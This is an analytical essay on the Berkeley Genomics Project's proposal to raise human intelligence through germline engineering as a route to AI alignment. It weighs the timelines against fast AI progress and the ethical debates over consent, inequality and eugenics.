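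Alignment would probably benefit less than capabilities research from the same increase in talent. Many people can work on improving AI systems at once, each trying many things and combining the ones that work. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the AGI they worry about. They often make progress by learning why a type of solution fails, and each researcher has to absorb those lessons before contributing. The work also demands patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws, which may not rise with IQ. Benson-Tilsen infers that alignment gains mainly from extremely intelligent people, whereas capabilities research also gains from the fairly intelligent. On this view, a gain of about 7 IQ points, roughly what embryo selection offers today, would help capabilities research more than alignment.

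Even speeding up AGI and alignment research equally might not help. Suppose, for illustration, that at the present pace someone will build AGI in 20 years and someone will solve alignment in 40. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, the dates become 10 and 20 years. Alignment still comes second, and the disaster happens ten years earlier. But the gap shrinks from 20 years to 10, so the acceleration would help if governments could halt AGI research just before it succeeded, because they would need to maintain the halt for only half as long.

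It is doubtful that the world could stop, for a related reason. Regulation depends less on brilliant ideas than on explaining the danger, giving politicians and voters time to absorb it, and resisting lobbyists. Most of the people involved are already alive, and germline engineering wouldn't make them more intelligent. If researchers speed up and regulators don't, regulation might fail suddenly past some threshold, much as governments have struggled to contain tax evasion and media piracy. In November, Benson-Tilsen argued that widely available amplification would also strengthen the majority who don't want AGI. That could become true, but only once amplified people make up a good part of the electorate.

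He meant part 2 as a broad search for objections, and says he considers many of them false or misleading as written. Some give him "real pause", though he doesn't say which. In March 2026 he still thought amplification was likely to reduce the risk, but said he wasn't sure.

### Solving alignment, or doing without AGI?

He is also uncertain about what more intelligent people would do. On Manifund, Kaarel Hänni rejected the aim of building an "alien god" that is nice to humans. He thought people should keep making themselves more intelligent indefinitely, which would help them understand why they shouldn't build AGI, reorganise society so that nobody does, and deal with poverty and disease themselves.

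Benson-Tilsen mostly agreed with this as a long-term vision but was unsure about it as a strategy. He replied that ten geniuses in a basement could in principle solve alignment, while stopping AGI research everywhere means persuading enormous numbers of people. He also thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would be hard to build and that no deliberate slowdown would succeed. In that case, research would keep bringing AGI closer, and solving alignment early would prevent more harm. He acknowledged that alignment might be even harder than he thought, and worldwide agreement easier.

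The basement example also fits exploratory AGI research, which a small group can do with ordinary computers. A year later, his view was somewhat closer to Hänni's. He wrote under *New cause area* that he had become "quite pessimistic" about solving alignment, and no longer knew whether the main benefit would come from children who solved it or from children who found some other way to make the world safe. His proposal had named solving alignment as the main benefit. If the other way is to prevent AGI by agreement, it relies on persuasion and regulation, which, by his own account, intelligence may speed up least.

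## Could it come in time, and should it be done?

Benson-Tilsen guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly get strong germline engineering to work within 5 to 10 years. They would make eggs and sperm from stem cells, and combine that with repeated editing, repeated selection or chromosome selection. He allows another 15 to 20 years for the first children to grow up and begin important research, since John von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at around 20. If the 5 to 10 years began at the end of 2026 and pregnancy added a year, the first of them would begin this research between about 2047 and 2057.

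These dates are close to a best case. The lower sum is 50 times the most that SFF planned to spend on its 2026 round, and the dates leave out the slow uptake and trouble with regulators that Benson-Tilsen himself expects. A commenter who discussed the timing with him guessed 50 years, or about 2076, reasoning that experimenters would have to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before trying larger changes on a second. The commenter called this a wild guess and had not looked into the field. Still, this delay comes from caution rather than difficulty in the biology, so more money would do little to shorten it.

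AI has been moving much faster. The evaluator METR estimated in its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that models from the AI developer Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto the same month that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results in theoretical computer science relied on. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* how the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and researchers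 posted simpler proofs within days.

The refutation matters here because Benson-Tilsen's definition of AGI includes scientific creativity, and he has guessed that once AI has that creativity, the rest would probably follow. Disproving a famous conjecture seems to show a good part of that creativity. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof much faster than anyone can check a new idea about ageing or about how an AGI will behave.

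TsviBT replies that people who expect AGI soon are too sure of themselves. In *New cause area*, from March 2026, he wrote that it makes no sense to put more than 80% on AGI arriving within 15 years. Two months later, a commenter on *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* asked whether he was counting on long timelines or on a pause in AI development. He answered "Both", and repeated that confidence in short timelines is unjustified with or without a pause. He wrote this before the autumn's results. Even if he is right that AGI has a 20% chance of taking more than 15 years, the plan needs more time than that, since the first amplified adults would start work in 21 years at the earliest.

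A pause would therefore have to be long. If developers would otherwise build AGI in 2032, say, governments would have to delay it by 15 to 25 years for the first of these adults to start work, and by longer for them to finish. Rafe Kennedy, who expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, donated partly with such a pause in mind. He wrote on Manifund that people should also plan for "winning the peace", because the world would still urgently need a lasting solution once a pause began.

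### What is an earlier start worth?

Benson-Tilsen answers the timing objection mainly with a calculation. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (TsviBT, 2022), he supposes that some plan would prevent AGI from destroying the world, and asks how much it helps to start the plan *n* years earlier. Starting earlier matters only if AGI would have arrived between the earlier finish date and the later one. The benefit is therefore roughly *f* × *n*, where *f* is the chance of AGI ruin in each year around that period. If the chance is 1% in each of the next 100 years, starting five years sooner lowers the risk by about five percentage points, provided the plan takes less than 100 years.

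Nobody knows how long the plan would take, so the full version averages over possible durations. For each duration *t*, he multiplies the probability that the plan takes *t* years by the probability that AGI arrives between *t* + *s*₁ and *t* + *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the early and late starting dates. He then adds up the products.

He applies this to intelligence amplification. For 20 years after the method exists, the amplified people have no chance of solving alignment. They then work through ten successive stages of research, each averaging two years, so the whole process averages 40 years. If the technology arrived between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036, as in his 5-to-10-year guess, the solution would come on average in the early or middle 2070s, well after the first children began their careers.

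With a 5% chance of AGI ruin in the next year, however long the world has already survived, having the method in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points. With a 3% chance, it lowers the risk by 3.1 points. The benefit is smaller at the higher risk because AGI is then more likely to arrive before the plan finishes on either schedule. He gives no results for annual risks above 5%, but the same formula yields them:

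| Yearly chance of AGI ruin | Plan finishes first, method in 10 years | Plan finishes first, method in 15 years | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 19% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.37% | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.003% | 0.001% | 0.002 |

Benson-Tilsen is right that the plan keeps some value even if we expect AGI fairly soon. A 5% yearly risk of AGI means even odds that it arrives within 14 years, and accelerating the plan by five years is still worth almost two percentage points. But the value collapses at the yearly risks that a forecast like Christiano's implies. A donor who takes that forecast seriously has to count on a pause to bring the yearly risk back down.

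The model also makes generous assumptions, most of which he points out. It assumes that AGI ruin is certain unless the plan succeeds, and that the amplified people almost certainly solve alignment within 50 years. He says readers should scale the results down if they doubt either assumption. He also treats the date of AGI as independent of the plan, though more intelligent people might bring AGI closer. He acknowledges that speeding up such a plan by five or ten years may be implausible. In March 2026 he called some of the background assumptions "rather questionable", but still thought that getting a solution in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the risk by about a percentage point.

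A smaller acceleration is easier to imagine for an organisation of two people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 2% chance of arriving in the year that a one-year acceleration would save, and that having amplified adults in time would cut the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points. A one-year acceleration would then cut that chance by 1 point (2% of 50), and a one-week acceleration by about 0.02 points, which is roughly one chance in 5,000 of preventing the catastrophe. That would be a large effect for one week, but nobody has measured how much BGP changes the date when amplification arrives, and the change could be a month, an hour or nothing.

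### Could AI do the work instead?

Riccardo Zucco, commenting on *New cause area*, suggested building a safe AI first and then using it to develop intelligence amplification faster and more safely than people could alone. This assumes that someone has already solved alignment, which is the problem Benson-Tilsen wants amplified people to work on.

A more modest version assumes only better research tools. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's 2024 survey of amplification methods expected frontier AI to speed up the science whether or not anyone planned for it. Benson-Tilsen replied that AI might help with parts of the research, but that people probably don't need it and so should start now. He added that humans would still have plenty to do. The advances of 2026 weaken this reply, because laboratory work that takes years today might soon take months.

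Even so, if AI solved every laboratory problem tomorrow, the first children would still have to grow up, and they would begin their research between about 2042 and 2047. AI would make more difference if it found a way to increase adults' intelligence. Zucco asked about such methods because adults can choose for themselves. Benson-Tilsen agreed that they are worth working on, but he considers them speculative, hard to speed up and in some cases dangerous. In May 2026 he wrote that something faster than reprogenetics would be nice, but that he saw no way that seemed likely to work.

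Benson-Tilsen hoped that the prospect of cures from human geniuses would weaken the case for AGI, even before any child had grown up. Zucco thought this a good point but doubted that society would give up AGI if it could get there first. Benson-Tilsen said he was quite uncertain, and hoped someone would study why researchers pursue AGI and what would make them stop. The schedule weakens his case, because a cure in the 2050s is a poor substitute for people who want AGI to cure those who are ill now.

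### The child's health and consent

A child born through germline engineering would live with any mistake for life, and can't agree to the risk beforehand. *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group critical of the technology, warns of irreversible health harms. Benson-Tilsen largely agrees on this point, and worries about children who survive birth with faulty epigenetic marks. He thinks researchers should try strong reprogenetics on animals, which could reveal physical harm. Animal trials would show less about effects on the mind, because human brains are exceptional and, as he notes, scientists lack a good way to test intelligence in animals.

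In his essay *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he argues that a child can't consent to any genome, chosen or natural, and that nature also harms children. He therefore thinks the best available arrangement is for parents to choose on the child's behalf. He says society should ask the children, once they grow up, what they think of the choices, and use their answers to guide later parents.

This is a sensible way to learn, but it is slow and doesn't help the first children. Waiting for one group to grow up before going further adds about 20 years, which accounts for much of the commenter's guess of 50. BGP wants the technology to be safe and to arrive early, and here those aims conflict. If parents chose large gains from the start, the children who could help with AI would also face the greatest risk.

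Zucco raised the related objection that people could blame their parents for the traits they chose, or for choosing none when other families did, whereas now they can blame only chance. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would probably happen. He said he would accept it, as someone who had no such help from his own parents and would like to give it to his children. He also thought the objection was too broad, since it applies to any new advantage that parents could give but might not want to.

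### Choosing a personality

Parents might want to select for personality as well as health and intelligence. In its Manifund proposal, BGP mentions nudging children towards being brave, kind, curious, reliable or determined. A reader of *Genomic emancipation*, the essay that sets out BGP's ideals, agreed with most of it but called selection for personality "very immoral" and feared that it could easily lead somewhere very dark.

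Kennedy wanted to screen out unusual cruelty, but suspected that it would be wrong to control a child's personality closely to serve some further goal, such as reducing the danger from AI. A commenter on an earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *Genetic enhancement as a cause area*, went further and wanted large gains in IQ to go together with low scores on the "dark tetrad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. The commenter also called for better measures of malevolence, ideally ones that nobody could cheat.

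Screening against cruelty is easier to defend than designing for kindness, because it rules out a few outcomes and leaves the rest open. It still requires a working predictor, and as Kennedy understood it, the usual method of adding up small genetic effects works less well for personality than for other traits. The same kind of predictor could also be used for worse purposes. Benson-Tilsen would oppose any work to refine a polygenic score for obedience, but he admits this is awkward, because scores for traits that parents legitimately want may be somewhat correlated with obedience.

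Zucco advised leaving personality out at first. He thought people might come to accept preventing disease and perhaps raising intelligence, but that choosing the details of a child's character would look like playing God and could turn them against all of it. Benson-Tilsen preferred to discuss every use openly from the start, for the sake of honesty, but he conceded that Zucco might be right about how to introduce the technology in practice.

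### Unequal access and pressure on parents

The early customers would probably be rich. The Wall Street Journal covered BGP in a 2025 report on high-IQ children in Silicon Valley, and Noema's *Optimized Offspring* describes today's embryo screening as part of a market that sorts people by whether they can buy a possible genetic advantage. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Gene Editing Frequently Asked Questions* warns of a society of genetic haves and have-nots. The Center adds that the children of the well-off could benefit even if the engineering didn't make them cleverer, because their families can also buy the best schooling and other opportunities.

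Benson-Tilsen agrees that "some weird rich people" would benefit first. He is confident that the price would later fall, quite possibly below today's price for in vitro fertilisation, if laboratories learn to make eggs from other cells. He would also let governments subsidise access, provided they didn't reward particular choices. Subsidies could deal with the price, but not with scores that predict less well for some ancestry groups. They would also come too late to prevent the first generation's advantages, which might last.

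Tyler Kolota suggested reducing lead poisoning as a much more equal way to raise intelligence. He wrote that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can raise IQ for less than $1 a point. He also thought the world needs people who can put existing ideas into practice more than it needs new ideas, and that this calls for raising average intelligence rather than producing a few geniuses. Benson-Tilsen said the charity's work was fantastic if that figure was right, but that humanity also lacks ideas that only extremely intelligent people are likely to have. He added that removing lead gives only a one-time gain.

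If the technology did become cheap, parents might find it hard to refuse. They could end up competing pointlessly, as when every family wants tall sons and no son ends up taller than his rivals. They could also face ugly social pressure. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a racist society that presses parents to have lighter-skinned children, and calls this kind of pressure "soft eugenics". His remedies are privacy about genetic choices, laws against genetic discrimination, and counsellors who inform parents without steering them. Where he is unsure, he prefers to allow more, because a society can see harm from freedom and regulate later, but can't see what a ban has prevented. However, children born before the regulation would have to live with the results of their parents' choices.

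Zucco feared that authoritarian governments would impose useful traits on their people, and that democracies would then feel forced to follow. Benson-Tilsen answered that such governments could already compel couples to use in vitro fertilisation and genetic testing, but as far as he knows they don't. He acknowledged that the temptation would grow as the technology became more powerful, and he would like international rules against coercion.

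### Is it eugenics?

In the first half of the twentieth century, governments in many countries practised eugenics, trying to improve their populations by controlling who had children. They sterilised hundreds of thousands of people by force or under pressure, and Nazi Germany went on to mass murder. The commenter huw, replying to *New cause area* in March 2026, saw BGP's cause as a return to eugenics as a subject. Huw argued that each new discussion drove away people from the groups eugenics had harmed and damaged the effective altruism movement's health work in poorer countries. Huw didn't believe anyone in the movement could discuss the subject without causing these harms, and was tired of writing the same comment every six months.

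Huw linked to several earlier disputes on the forum and to articles on Reflective Altruism, a blog by the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Human biodiversity part 4*, Thorstad criticises the blogger Scott Alexander's engagement with "human biodiversity", a modern form of race science. The article is part of a series on the idea's place among writers linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community. The series is not evidence about BGP's own views, but it helps explain why some readers didn't give a new proposal from the same circle the benefit of the doubt.

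Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposes racism and any policy that pays or pressures particular people to have children or not to. He generally avoids the word "enhancement" because it seems to presume some notion of what is better, and so of what is good. He regards that presumption as a core outlook of eugenics. He has worked a good deal on how society could use reprogenetics without eugenic aims, but said he had not thought much about the separate question of whether a movement could make the difference from eugenics clear to newcomers.

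Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021), in *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended*, complain that ethicists spend too much time on whether to apply the word and too little on which practices are acceptable. In his essay, Benson-Tilsen goes beyond the word to consider what made eugenics wrong. He rejects the answer that it was wrong only because it was coercive. A government that paid light-skinned people to have more children would force nobody, but the policy would still be wrong. He thinks the core of eugenics is the belief that some traits are good and others bad for everyone, so society should make sure children have the good ones. He would instead leave the choice to each child's parents, however much society might gain from a different one.

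But BGP's case to donors starts from a similar premise, that intelligence is a trait whose spread could save humanity. Benson-Tilsen sees the danger and calls for a "motivational firewall". He works on the technology because of AI, but he wants BGP to offer it to parents to use for their own reasons, and never to pressure anyone by citing humanity's need. This is a real difference from the eugenicists, but the firewall depends on the restraint of whoever controls the technology. A government that believed his argument about AI would have an unusually strong motive to pressure parents into having geniuses.

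The commenter titotal argued that Benson-Tilsen won't have much say over how society uses the technology once it exists. If Bulgarians adopted it and Romanians banned it, titotal expected Bulgarians to treat Romanians as inferior, as groups that believed in their own genetic superiority have done before. Benson-Tilsen thought the children would be too varied, and too much like everyone else, to form a distinct class, though he acknowledged that he might be underestimating the risk. His answer is plausible for small gains spread across many countries, but less plausible for gains of 50 points in the few places that adopted the technology first.

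*Human Enhancement for Whom* helps explain why these disputes are hard to settle. Parents, the child and the rest of the world all have legitimate interests in what sort of child is born, and those interests can conflict. Benson-Tilsen's rule settles most of these conflicts in the parents' favour. This guards against the state, which did the most harm in the past, but gives the child less protection from the parents.

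### The law and the public

More than 40 countries formally prohibit human germline modification, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The United States blocks it by restricting Food and Drug Administration spending. The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016 barred the agency from using funds to acknowledge an application for a trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable genetic modification. The agency must treat such an application as not received, so the trial can't legally begin. Congress has renewed the provision in later funding laws. The provision doesn't stop companies from selling services that let couples choose among their unmodified embryos. It is less clear how it would apply to an embryo whose chromosomes were selected but not edited.

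Public opinion gives Congress little reason to hurry. Benson-Tilsen puts support at roughly 45% for preventing disease and 30% for raising intelligence, and sees this as a sign that people are open to discussion. Zucco expected stronger resistance and pointed out that genetically modified crops are still banned or distrusted in many places despite evidence that they are mostly safe.

A developer could go abroad. The commenter who guessed 50 years thought a small country with good laboratories, perhaps Singapore or Costa Rica, might take a hands-off attitude in return for a large investment. Benson-Tilsen, however, wants a liberal and diverse democracy (he has the United States in mind) to develop the technology first, so that other countries have a good example to copy.
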